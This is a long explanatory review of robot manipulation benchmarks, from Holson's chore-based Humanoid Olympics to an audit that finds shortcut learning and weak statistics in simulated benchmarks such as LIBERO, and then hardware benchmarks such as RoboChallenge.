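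| Fingertips | Roll up matching socks | Use a dog poop bag | Peel an orange without tools |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper | Wash a greasy pan |

Short notes give the details of the tasks. In the sandwich task, the robot has to open and close the jar and cut the sandwich in half. In the key task, a person drops a ring with at least two keys and a keychain into the robot's open hand, and the robot has to turn the right key in the lock without putting the ring down.

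An entry is one uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. Despite the name, the robot doesn't need legs. It can be a pair of arms on a wheeled base, but not a single-purpose machine such as an industrial orange peeler. The robot may take up to ten times as long as Holson did. He once programmed a robot to get through a self-closing pull door, but it took over four minutes and needed a special doorstop, so it would have failed this test. Later entrants can challenge a winner if they are at least 25% faster.

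Holson judges the entries and reserves the right to be arbitrary about the spirit of the challenge. Another judge might disagree with him about whether a shirt is "tolerably folded", whereas BEHAVIOR's automatic checker applies the same test to every result. But Holson can also reject a result that meets the written conditions in a silly way, such as putting four candles in one gift basket.

### Why doors and keys rather than races

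The World Humanoid Robot Games, an athletics and fighting competition, had disappointed Holson. As far as he could tell, all the kickboxers were the same small robot running the same code. He thought people cared much more about robots that do chores.

How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for robots. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that many robots that do impressive backflips in videos still struggle to climb stairs or grab a glass of water. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after the computer scientist Hans Moravec. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence, the developer of π0.5, attributes it partly to evolution, which prepared people to handle objects but not to do calculus. People also rarely write down how to scrub a pan, so a model trained on text learns little about it.

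The same contrast appeared at the Beijing games of August 2026, where humanoids broke sprint records but had trouble hammering nails, according to Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026). Il Foglio's *Record-breaking humanoids. AgiBot tops the Olympic medal table* (2026) reports that the 2027 games are due to include cooking complex dishes and ironing. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT, told Scientific American that people who see a robot do one thing well wrongly assume it has a human's general competence. That warning applies to videos of robots making sandwiches as much as to videos of them running.

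Holson chose his tasks to expose the limits of how teams typically trained robots in 2025. They teleoperated a robot through an activity of 10 to 30 seconds, repeated this hundreds of times and trained a neural network to imitate the recordings. Holson thought the resulting robots had little sense of force at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and a precision of only 1 to 3 centimeters. A robot can fold a towel despite all four limits, so the popular laundry videos showed little about how well robots could do other chores.

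He meant most of his tasks to go beyond at least one of these limits. Opening a door requires a hard grip and twist, but the hand slips if the robot pulls outside the door's arc. Using a key requires precision and force while the hand shifts its grip. Dress shirts have buttons, and their sleeves are too narrow for most robot hands. He included greasy pans because many chores are wet and robots usually aren't built for water.

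### Physical Intelligence's attempt

IHMC Robotics had won the bronze medal for doors by mid-October 2025, with a time of 18 seconds. In December, Physical Intelligence published videos of 11 tasks. They covered all the tool tasks and wet tasks, plus the pull door, the T-shirt, the sock, the dog poop bag and the orange. The company used a tool on the orange, which broke the rules, so it counts only 10 successes. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* gives the total as 11.

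The company fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, the successor to π0.5, on recordings of each task, using less than nine hours of data for most of them. The resulting policies succeeded in 52% of trials on average and had an average progress score of 72%. If a success counts as 100% progress, the failed trials averaged (72 − 52) ÷ 48, or about 42%, so a typical failure came well into the task.

For comparison, the company also trained a standard vision-language model on the tasks without the earlier robot training. This baseline never completed a task and averaged 9% progress. Hardware is unlikely to explain the gap between it and π0.6, because the company tested both on the same chores with its own robots. The result is good evidence that a few hours of recordings aren't enough for a model that has never controlled a robot. But it doesn't show that π0.6 is better than other companies' robot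 models, since the comparison didn't include any of them.

### Was the body or the policy being tested?

Physical Intelligence's robots have simple pincer grippers and no force sensors. Researchers can check whether such a robot is physically capable of a task by having a person control it. The training recordings provide this check, because people had to do the tasks through the robot before the policy could imitate them. The hardware was therefore capable of the 11 filmed tasks, and the policy probably caused most of the failures, though the operators may have had a better view than the robot's cameras provided.

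Physical Intelligence didn't attempt the dress shirt because it believed its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, a problem it hopes to fix in its next hardware. Because it ruled out the task on hardware grounds alone, nobody learned whether the policy could have managed the buttons. The wide gripper may rule out only the most obvious method, since a person can also turn a sleeve by gathering the fabric and pulling it through.

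The company changed the orange-peeling task by having the robot use a metal tool, because its gripper couldn't peel an orange. The policy still had to keep track of which parts it had peeled and press hard enough to remove the skin without damaging the fruit. The result therefore tests the policy, but on an easier task than Holson's, which tested fingertip strength and precision.

The company also changed the key task. Its robot picked the key up from a table instead of receiving it in the hand, and used both grippers to turn it the right way round. Holson had wanted to test whether a hand can reposition an object it is already holding. A pincer can barely do this, but a second arm makes it unnecessary. The policy still had to align and insert the key, so the video shows precision but not the finger skill that the task was designed to test. Holson later listed the one-handed version as unclaimed.

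In two other tasks, the robot's body made the work harder but didn't prevent success. The gripper's shape made it hard to turn the sock inside out, but about eight hours of recordings were enough to train the policy. The dog poop bag has to go over the gripper, where it covers the wrist camera, as the company explained in posts copied by LunarCrush. Both results reflect well on the policy, but a team with slimmer fingers or a better-placed camera on its robot might need less data, so hours of training data aren't a fair way to compare policies on different robots.

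Physical Intelligence also did some tasks with arms on a fixed stand, although Holson had meant the list for mobile robots. He was undecided about whether this should count and polled his readers. The company doesn't expect a mobile base to make these tasks harder. That is plausible for spreading peanut butter, but a robot that drives up to a table stops in a slightly different place each time, which changes its reach and camera view. The company did repeat the key task on a mobile robot.

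The company didn't film the two push doors or the rolled socks, but it also didn't call them physically impossible for its robot, as it did the shirt and the orange, so their absence isn't evidence of failure. A task can stay unclaimed simply because nobody sent in a video. The silver door was still unclaimed in early 2026, even though the company had already done the pull door, which Holson considered harder.

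Future entrants could also win medals by changing the hardware. According to The Robot Report, the company Generalist uses different arms and grippers, including spatulas, for different jobs. Holson forbids external tools for the orange, but it isn't obvious whether a sharp edge built into a robot's finger would count as one. If Physical Intelligence fits a narrower gripper and then hangs the shirt, its medal count will rise even if its policy is no better.

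### What one video can show

Holson's format costs almost nothing to run because he needs no laboratory and teams use the robots they already have. Anyone can understand the tasks, such as washing a pan. Entrants also can't present only the tasks that suit them as the whole test, as they can in promotional videos. Physical Intelligence gave this as a reason for trying the list.

A single success is also enough to settle some questions. If someone believes that a robot can't spread peanut butter without sensing force, one honest video proves them wrong. It is much weaker evidence of how often the robot succeeds, because a team can keep filming until an attempt works. If a policy succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

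1 − (1 − p)^k

The last column of the table gives the chance of ten successes in a row, which is p¹⁰:

| True success rate | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 20 attempts | Ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Almost 0% |
| 52% | 97% | Almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 90% |

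A team whose policy fails nine times in ten can probably record a usable video in an afternoon, and it would look the same as a video of a policy that almost never fails. If Holson had asked for ten successes in a row without a cut, a policy with a 52% success rate would have needed nearly 700 attempts at the streak on average. The rule would have made entries longer and resets more tedious, but viewers would have learned much more from each medal.

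Holson's rules don't require a success rate, so the 52% is public only because Physical Intelligence chose to publish it. The company added that it hadn't done everything it could to raise the figure. A month earlier, it had reported that reinforcement learning could cut failures on its hardest tasks by as much as half.

As in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, entrants know the tasks and can prepare for each one. Physical Intelligence calls the list a good test of generalist ability because the tasks are varied and someone else chose them. This is partly right, since one pre-trained model adapted to ten very different chores with little data. But the company trained the model for each chore, and the videos don't show how it would handle an eleventh without new recordings. Holson told Scientific American that the robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. In his view, each step toward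 handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data.

### Holson's reaction and the second list

Teams completed nearly everything in about three months. Holson had expected them to win some bronze medals within a month or two, and the hardest golds after a year or more. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, a robotics newsletter from early 2026, quotes his explanation of where he went wrong. He had thought that spreading and wiping needed force feedback, that keys and socks needed hands with many fingers, and that cleaning a gripper needed a robot built to get wet, but Physical Intelligence did all of these tasks with cameras and pincers.

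Wrist cameras seem to make up for much of the missing sense of touch. When the robot presses a knife into bread, the camera records the blade bending and the bread flattening, and the policy can estimate the force from the images. Holson said this worked far better than he had expected.

He has since cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He still expects a long gap between a video and a product, and points out that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009 but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Brooks, whose company builds warehouse robots, is more pessimistic about humanoids. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect them to match people at manual work, for less money, within decades. Both forecasts could be right, because a home robot could be useful long before it matched a person at manual work in general.

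In early 2026 Holson published 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Several, such as catching a thrown egg or driving in a nail, require quick movement, which nothing on the first list did. Others combine different skills. To turn to page 67 of a paperback, the robot has to read the page numbers while handling the paper. A robot gets 46 minutes to put on a duvet cover because the task took Holson so long.

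He also tightened one success criterion. Readers had complained that robots in the cleaning videos seemed to wave a sponge around without cleaning much, so the new list includes a large ketchup spill that the robot must clean up without leaving residue. But he dropped the rule that videos run at normal speed, because he couldn't get companies to follow it. Without it, viewers can't tell from the video alone whether a robot met the time limit.

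Three of the original tasks were still unclaimed at that point: the silver door, the dress shirt and the orange. Sunday Robotics had rolled the socks. In April 2026, GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported that a robot from the Chinese company Robotera, also translated as Star Motion Era, had peeled an orange by hand. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that this took 1 minute 47 seconds, against 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence. It also reports that Robotera's robot opened the lock in 49 seconds, against 66, and learned to turn the sock from 120 recordings, against 176.

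Machine Heart credits Robotera's VLA for these results. The orange result is weak evidence for that. One robot used its hands and the other used a metal tool, so the difference in time reflects hardware and method as well as policy. For the sock, fewer recordings could mean that the model learns faster or that the hand is better suited to socks. The reported figures are times and numbers of recordings, so they don't show whether Robotera's success rate is higher than Physical Intelligence's 52%.

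## LIBERO, CALVIN and three other simulated benchmarks: what an audit found

Each medal in Holson's contest depends on one video, which shows little about how often the robot succeeds. Simulated benchmarks avoid this problem because a developer can run thousands of trials without resetting a scene by hand. Researchers who publish a new VLA usually report its score on at least one of them, most often LIBERO. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, 2026) counted 79 arXiv papers from March 2026 alone that reported LIBERO results. They examined LIBERO and four other popular benchmarks (CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0) to see whether a high score is good evidence of general skill at handling objects.

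The most direct check would be to compare each benchmark's ranking with a ranking on real tasks. Jiang and colleagues consider this impractical because researchers haven't agreed on a set of real tasks and retraining every policy on the same recordings would cost too much. Instead, they looked for four ways a policy could score high, or appear to beat an earlier one, without being more capable.

### The tasks

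LIBERO has 40 tasks for one simulated arm at a table, in four groups of ten called suites. In the Spatial suite, the robot picks up the same kind of object from different places. In Object, it puts different groceries into a basket. In Goal, the layout stays the same and the action changes, for example from turning on a stove to putting a bowl on it. The tasks in Long have more steps. *OASIS* (2026) describes the usual procedure: a policy trains on 50 teleoperated recordings of each task and then attempts each task 50 times, for 500 trials per suite. The test tasks differ from the training tasks only in the starting positions of the objects, and *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes these differences as too small to see.

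CALVIN (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a policy can follow several instructions in a row. Each scene has a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a button, a switch and three colored blocks. The policy gets a chain of five instructions, such as opening the drawer and then pushing a block into it. Its score is the average number of instructions it completes, from 0 to 5, over 1,000 chains. In the most common version, the policy trains in three scenes and is tested in a fourth, where the parts of the desk look different and are in different places. The test instructions also use wordings that don't appear in the training data.

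SimplerEnv is meant to predict how policies would rank on real robots, so its scenes imitate real laboratory setups. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) reports that the simulated ranking matched the real one on all but one of the tasks compared. In the version that Jiang and colleagues examined, a small arm called the WidowX stacks blocks and moves a carrot, a spoon and an eggplant. Each of the four tasks has 24 fixed starting arrangements, which makes 96 trials.

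RoboCasa has tasks such as moving food from a counter to a cabinet, set in kitchens with different layouts and styles. The audit used a version with 24 tasks. RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks for robots with two arms, such as stacking bowls or passing a microphone from one hand to the other. Its randomized version varies the background, lighting and table height, and adds clutter to the table.

### A model that cannot read instructions

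LIBERO's tasks come with instructions such as "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". To test whether a high score shows that a policy understands language, Jiang and colleagues trained a deliberately small model with 90 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The model combines a pretrained image encoder with a small network that outputs actions, and has no language component and no earlier training on robot data.

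The small model receives a task number instead of a written instruction, which is possible because LIBERO's instructions come from a fixed public list. The model stores a separate set of values for each number, and these values start out random. Suppose the salad dressing task is number 7. When the model trains on a recording of that task, the training program adjusts set 7 along with the rest of the network, until the values and the camera images together produce the recorded movements. In the test, the model combines set 7 with the new images. The values have no connection to the words "salad" or "basket", so the model couldn't respond to a request that isn't on LIBERO's list. The Robot Learning Collective's BEHAVIOR policy also received a code for each chore instead of a description.

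On CALVIN, the researchers gave all wordings of a task the same number, which also bypassed the unfamiliar wordings that Mees and colleagues had included to make the test harder.

The table compares the small model with a frequently cited VLA and with the best published result, leaving out policies that used reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Small model | Frequently cited VLA | Best published result |
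|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% (OpenVLA) | 99.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 100.0% | 88.4% (OpenVLA) | 100.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% (OpenVLA) | 99.5% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4% | 53.7% (OpenVLA) | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, new scene | 3.24 of 5 | 2.48 of 5 (RoboFlamingo) | 4.78 of 5 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomized | 59.4% | 72.8% (X-VLA) | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 49.6% (GR00T N1) | 79.2% |
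| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 0.0% | 95.8% (X-VLA) | 97.9% |

On three of LIBERO's four suites, the small model scores within one percentage point of the best result. It scores well above OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, on all four. A policy can get a high LIBERO score without language understanding, a large model or broad robot training, so a high score isn't evidence of any of them.

These LIBERO scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers saved several versions of the model during training and reported the one that did best on the test. LIBERO's rules allow this, since the benchmark has no separate set of trials for choosing a version. The versions from the last training step averaged 95.1% over the four suites, compared with 97.6% for the best ones. The lower average is still high enough to support the argument.

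The RoboCasa score was probably low because the kitchens and objects varied too much for a small model trained on 50 recordings per task. The missing instructions weren't the cause, since Jiang and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and so no model needed instructions to tell tasks apart. On SimplerEnv, where the training instructions don't come from a short fixed list, they gave the model a text encoder, and it still failed every trial.

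### Do real VLAs take the shortcut?

A good policy would also score highly on LIBERO, so the small model's success doesn't show that VLAs ignore instructions. Jiang and colleagues compare this to a written driving test that someone could pass by memorizing the answers, although many of the people who pass it can drive.

Direct tests suggest that some VLAs ignore instructions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, a blank instruction. Its success rate barely changed on the Object suite, though it fell substantially on Long. They also asked policies for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success rates fell almost to zero, and the robots often still reached for the original object. Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing instruction with "xxx", and the robot still picked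 up the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle from the scene, the gripper closed where the bottle usually stood.

*Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training* (Bhatia, Allada and colleagues, 2026) also found that the starting positions of objects in the Object suite vary less than LIBERO's designers intended. The task files allow the target to start anywhere in a square 5 centimeters wide, but in six of the ten tasks it always starts at the same point. On one task, the researchers tested a controller that used the same stored target position in every trial. It succeeded in 25 of 30 trials with the official placements, but in only 10 of 30 when the target could start anywhere in the square. When they gave the controller the target's true position, it succeeded in all 30, so the robot could reach the wider placements. The experiment covers one task and doesn't establish that any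 trained policy relies on the fixed positions.

### Why averages often can't settle a comparison

New papers often claim the best result because their average is a point or two higher than the previous best. Jiang and colleagues checked whether such differences could be due to chance, using a paired test that compares two policies' results from the same starting arrangements.

Suppose a new policy B has a higher average than an older policy A on a LIBERO suite with T = 10 tasks and S = 50 trials per task. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. For each starting arrangement, δ is B's result minus A's. It is 1 if only B succeeded, −1 if only A succeeded, and 0 if both got the same result. For each task t, dₜ is the sum of the 50 values of δ, and sₜ is the number of arrangements where the results differed. The test calculates

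Z = Σdₜ ÷ √( S/(S − 1) × Σ(sₜ − dₜ²/S) )

where Σ means adding up over the ten tasks. The top of the fraction is B's lead in successes, and the bottom estimates how much that lead would vary by chance. If Z is above 1.645, the lead is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Most papers publish only averages. These determine the top of the fraction but not the bottom, which depends on whether the two policies failed in the same trials. Suppose A succeeded in 470 of 500 trials (94%) and B in 480 (96%), with the failures spread evenly over the tasks:

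| Which trials failed | Only B succeeded | Only A succeeded | Z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failed wherever B failed, and in 10 more trials | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | Yes |
| A and B never failed in the same trial | 30 | 20 | 1.40 | No |

Both rows would appear in a paper as 94% for A and 96% for B. In the first, B succeeded in every trial where A did, and in some where A failed. In the second, each policy succeeded in many trials where the other failed, and B's lead of ten could easily be due to chance.

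Jiang and colleagues derived the smallest and largest possible values of the fraction's denominator for any pair of averages. By their formulas, if A has 470 successes, a lead of 1 or 2 for B is never significant. A lead of 3 to 11 may be significant, depending on which trials failed. A lead of 12 or more, which puts B at 96.4% or higher, is always significant.

Scores near 100% leave no room for a statistically significant improvement. The best published score on the Spatial suite is 99.8%, or 499 successes in 500 trials. A perfect policy would succeed in only one more trial, which is too small a difference to show that it was better, even if both teams published every result.

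On LIBERO, the published averages were enough to show that 19.8% of the claimed improvements were statistically significant. The share was 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Some of the remaining 80% on LIBERO may turn out to be significant once researchers publish the result of each trial, and others may be real improvements that are too small to detect in 500 trials. Jiang and colleagues point out that fewer papers have reported results on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0, so successive records are further apart, which could explain the higher shares there.

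A significant difference can also be misleading if the developers used the test trials to choose the best version of their policy. On the Long suite, the small model's best version scored 92.4% and its last version 88.0%. With 500 trials each, that gap is significant regardless of which trials each version failed. Part of the gap may be a real difference between the versions, but the best version would still probably score below 92.4% on new trials.

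Even in simulation, another laboratory may not be able to repeat a trial exactly. Jiang and colleagues ran the same policy from the same starting arrangement on computers with different processors. In one Goal task, the simulated physics differed very slightly at the first step. The difference reached the camera images at step 54, the robot's actions at step 58 and the success check at step 88. A small mismatch between a published score and another team's rerun therefore doesn't prove that either team made a mistake.

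### Moving the blocks

Policies can also become too closely adapted to a benchmark over time. Jiang and colleagues distinguish two forms of this *overfitting*. A policy may do well only on the trials in the official test set, or only under the narrow range of conditions from which those trials come.

CALVIN's official test always starts the blocks in the same positions, although they could start anywhere within a certain range during training. The researchers drew new positions from that training range and kept everything else the same:

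| Policy | Tasks completed, official positions | Tasks completed, new positions | All five completed, official positions | All five completed, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 70.9% | 45.9% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 43.1% | 29.6% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 20.9% | 14.5% |

All three policies did much worse, and the drops are far too large to be chance. Each lost a similar share of its original score (25%, 23% and 21%), and their ranking didn't change. Jiang and colleagues note that the later policies lost more in absolute terms, which would fit a field that is gradually adapting to the test, but those policies also started with higher scores.

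The official positions may also be easier than most others in the range, for example because the blocks are in convenient places for the gripper. Scores would then drop on other positions even for a policy that nobody had tuned to the test. Whatever the cause, the official score overstates how well these policies handle the range of positions they saw in training.

The researchers found little sign that policies had adapted to particular trials. On LIBERO, they generated new starting arrangements by the original method and ran three policies 10,000 times each. No success rate changed by more than 0.62 percentage points. New instruction chains on CALVIN changed the average by at most 0.11 tasks. However, the new LIBERO arrangements came from the same narrow range as the originals, so the result doesn't show how the policies would do with objects in other places.

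On SimplerEnv, the effect depended on both the policy and the change. In the official stacking task, the robot puts a green block on a yellow one. When the researchers reversed the colors in the instruction, CogACT's success rate fell from 20.8% to 9.7%, while X-VLA's fell from 59.7% to 53.1%, a drop that could be chance. When they started the blocks on top of other blocks instead of on the table, CogACT's rate hardly changed, but X-VLA's fell to 31.3%. SimplerEnv has a single fixed camera, which makes height hard to judge, so X-VLA may have learned to assume that blocks stand on the table, though the experiment didn't test this. The training recordings include stacked blocks and both color orders, so neither change is entirely new to the policies.

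### Training next to the test

Policies for SimplerEnv's WidowX tasks usually train on BridgeData V2, a large set of recordings from real robots, and are then tested in simulation. A high score from a policy trained this way suggests that it can handle the difference between real and simulated settings. But SimplerEnv doesn't restrict the training data, so a team can remove that difference by recording its training data in the simulator.

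Jiang and colleagues did this with policies of only 22 million parameters, one for each of the four tasks. A program generated 120 successful recordings per task in the same simulator, five for each official starting arrangement, with the objects shifted by at most a few millimeters and rotated by up to 15 degrees. The four policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials overall, or 94.8%. The reported result for X-VLA, a single model with 0.9 billion parameters and broad training on real and simulated robots, was 92 of 96, or 95.8%.

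The small policies are almost certainly much less capable than X-VLA outside these 96 trials. The researchers also adjusted the program that made the recordings until the policies scored well, because they only wanted to show that such a score was possible. They succeeded, so a SimplerEnv score means little unless the developers also report their training data. SimplerEnv has successfully predicted real rankings, but that is no reason to expect a policy trained only on simulated images to get the same results on a real robot. Jiang and colleagues suggest that benchmarks either restrict the training data or require entrants to report how similar it is to the test.

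This check matters less for the other four benchmarks, because their training data covers or nearly covers the test conditions. A high score on them therefore doesn't look like evidence of generalization to a new setting.

### LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO

Two groups have built harder versions of LIBERO. LIBERO-Plus, by Fei and colleagues, has 10,030 test cases with seven kinds of change, including a different camera position, a different starting pose for the arm, reworded instructions and moved objects. Policies that are nearly equal on LIBERO get very different scores on it:

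| Policy | LIBERO | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | LIBERO-Plus overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 79.5% | 69.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 1.8% | 46.2% | 69.6% | 42.9% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 58.8% | 53.6% |

UniVLA ranks above π0 on LIBERO but well below it on LIBERO-Plus. The fairly high scores with reworded instructions don't show that the policies follow instructions, because rewording wouldn't affect a policy that ignores them. Fei and colleagues ran their blank-instruction test to check whether the policies were ignoring instructions.

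LIBERO-PRO, by Zhou and colleagues, changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the task itself or the surroundings. Moving the objects had the largest effect. With the objects moved in the Goal suite, OpenVLA and π0 failed every trial and π0.5 succeeded in 38%. On standard LIBERO, OpenVLA succeeds in about three-quarters of trials and the other two in well over 90%. The robots tended to reach for where the object had been in training. In another test, a policy that could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks consistently failed when it had to do both in sequence.

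Both groups see these results as evidence that policies memorize LIBERO instead of learning its tasks. Jiang and colleagues object that many of the changes go beyond the training data. If a policy has only ever seen a scene from one camera position, it may fail from another because it generalizes poorly, even if it learned the original task properly. Their own CALVIN experiment avoids this problem by keeping the blocks within the range seen in training.

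An experiment by Fei and colleagues partly supports the objection. They trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional recordings with varied scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so much of that weakness came from a lack of variety in the training data. But with a different starting pose for the arm, its success rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The objection also applies less well to the tomato sauce test. LIBERO has tasks with both the soup and the sauce, and a robot that brings the soup when someone asks for the sauce hasn't followed the instruction.

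Poor generalization is as much of a problem as memorization for someone who wants to use a robot, since the camera will rarely be exactly where it was in training. LIBERO-Plus is therefore a useful test of robustness, as long as developers say what they trained their policy on. *Being-H0.7* (2026) reports two scores for this reason, one after training only on standard LIBERO and one after adding the LIBERO-Plus recordings.

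Newer policies do better, but more on some changes than others. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reaches 98.3% under changed lighting but 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% with a different arm pose. The method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) makes a policy much less sensitive to visual changes but leaves its problems with language and arm poses largely unsolved.

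### What a high score still shows

A policy that scores 98% on LIBERO has learned 40 simulated tasks from recordings and can repeat them reliably under almost the same conditions. This is an achievement, but a small model can now come close to that score. Low scores are more informative. If a new VLA gets 70% on the Object suite, where the small model gets 100%, something is probably wrong with its training or its software. Jiang and colleagues recommend using the benchmarks to find bugs and to compare a policy with its earlier versions.

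Large differences on CALVIN can still be meaningful. X-VLA completed about 0.9 more tasks per chain than GR-1 with the official block positions, and still completed about 0.6 more with the new ones. But a half-point difference between two policies near the top of LIBERO is almost no evidence of which is better.

High scores on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 are better evidence of skill, because the small model is far behind the best policies there. Even so, RoboTwin 2.0's average includes some easy tasks. The small model lifted a pot in every randomized trial, but succeeded in only 5% of trials at moving a stapler onto a pad. The audit tested for overfitting only on LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv, so RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 may have the same weakness. The best published result on RoboTwin 2.0 is already 96%, which leaves little room to distinguish future policies. None of the four checks used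 a real robot, so a benchmark could pass them all and still rank policies differently from a test on hardware.

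## RoboChallenge, RoboDojo and ManipulationNet: giving every entrant the same robot or the same objects

A simulator gives every policy an identical robot, but organizers of hardware tests have to arrange this themselves. RoboChallenge and RoboDojo keep robots at their own sites, and entrants control them over the internet. ManipulationNet supplies laboratories with identical sets of objects, and each laboratory uses its own robot. A high rank on ManipulationNet may therefore be partly due to a better arm or gripper, which makes it weaker evidence of a good policy than a high rank on RoboChallenge or RoboDojo.

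### Controlling a robot in someone else's laboratory

Yakefu and colleagues, most of whom work at the robotics company Dexmal, opened RoboChallenge in October 2025 with ten robots of four types. The UR5 and the ARX-5 are single arms with six joints, the Franka Panda is a single arm with seven, and the Cobot Magic Aloha has two arms on a movable platform. The team wanted robots that many researchers already used, that could run around the clock and that it could replace with identical ones. The ARX-5 and the Aloha break down much more often than the UR5 but cost much less. When a robot fails during a test, staff repair it and resume the test.

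RoboChallenge's first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks on or around a table, such as stacking bowls, plugging in network cables and sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Each task uses one type of robot. Entrants download up to 1,000 recordings of each task, train their policies and request a test.

Yakefu and colleagues rejected three existing ways of connecting a policy to the robots. The first was for entrants to submit the trained model, but the organizers would struggle to match the software versions and graphics cards it needs, and its developers couldn't fix problems on a computer they don't control. The second was to package the model with its software, which hadn't solved these problems in earlier competitions the team had entered. The third, used by RoboArena, leaves the model on the entrant's computer, and the evaluator's program sends it observations and gets actions back. This requires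 an internet address that outside computers can reach, which many networks don't provide. This method also suits policies that stop to compute between movements better than policies that need precise control of timing.

On RoboChallenge, the entrant's program contacts the robot instead. It requests camera images and joint readings, which arrive with exact timestamps, and sends movements to a queue. The robot carries them out in order, and the program can't withdraw a movement once it is queued. The program can request a new image while the arm is moving, so a policy can work out its next movements before the arm finishes the current ones. The model stays on the entrant's computer, and the entrant doesn't have to load it until a few minutes before the test.

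This privacy makes cheating easier because the organizers can't check which program is sending the commands. An entrant could claim to have one generalist policy while switching between separately trained ones, or could have a person control the robot. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but rely on entrants to be honest and encourage them to publish their code.

Entrants may also train a separate policy for each task if they declare it. They can group these policies under one name if all come from the same base model, so a single row of the ranking may represent 30 policies.

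### Restoring the scene from a photograph

RoboChallenge's testers restore a scene by matching it to photographs of the opening moments of recordings that the organizers held back from the training data. Yakefu and colleagues found that this method gave more stable results than having experienced testers place the objects from memory. Testers also don't need to know how people did the task in the recordings, which makes it easier to add staff.

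The photograph doesn't control the lighting or the slow drift of the cameras. The team leaves these uncontrolled on purpose, because a useful policy should cope with such small changes. But two entries tested months apart face slightly different conditions, which could explain a small difference between their scores.

Yakefu and colleagues distinguish stable scores from a fair ranking. If the lighting makes every policy five points worse one week, the scores are unstable, but the ranking of policies tested that week is still fair. To keep rankings fair, they propose a blind, randomized comparison like the Toyota group's, which they may use for future competitions. RoboChallenge's regular service tests one policy at a time, so its ranking lacks this safeguard.

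Using the same photographs for every entrant also lets teams adapt to the arrangements shown. Yakefu and colleagues hadn't seen this by the launch. But CALVIN scores fell when the blocks weren't in their official positions, and Table30's scores may also overstate how well policies handle other arrangements.

### From 43% to nearly 70%

The launch ranking had five entries, each with ten trials per task:

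| Policy | Training | Success rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Separately for each task | 42.7% | 61.8 |
| π0 | Separately for each task | 28.3% | 46.4 |
| π0.5 | One model per robot type | 17.7% | 31.3 |
| CogACT | Separately for each task | 11.7% | 21.8 |
| π0 | One model per robot type | 9.0% | 20.2 |

Another table in the same paper lists the top entry at 43.7%, a difference of three successes in 300 trials. This discrepancy is negligible compared with the entry's lead over the separately trained π0.

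π0.5's success rate was 25 points higher with separate training, but the gap also reflects the amount of data, because the shared models trained on only about 50 recordings of each task. The shared π0.5 did better on a few tasks. For example, it cleared a dining table in 3 of 10 trials, compared with 1 of 10 for the separately trained model.

The five entries averaged a 42% success rate on simple picking and placing, 8% on tasks with soft materials such as cloth, and 5% on tasks where the same view can appear at different stages. In one task, no policy ever managed to press a pink, a blue and a green button in that order. The policies received only the current images, so they had no record of which buttons they had already pressed.

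By November 2026, the top success rate had risen to nearly 70%, according to *榜单之外* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Policies have clearly improved at these 30 tasks, but it is less clear how much they have improved at others, since entrants have had the tasks and recordings for a year.

Comparisons between entries can also mislead if they leave out how each policy was trained. Wizwand's page of collected results, *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, lists a policy called DM0 at 37.3% in February 2026 and π0.5 at 17.7%. DM0 looks twice as good because 17.7% is the result for the shared version of π0.5. The separately trained version had already scored higher than DM0.

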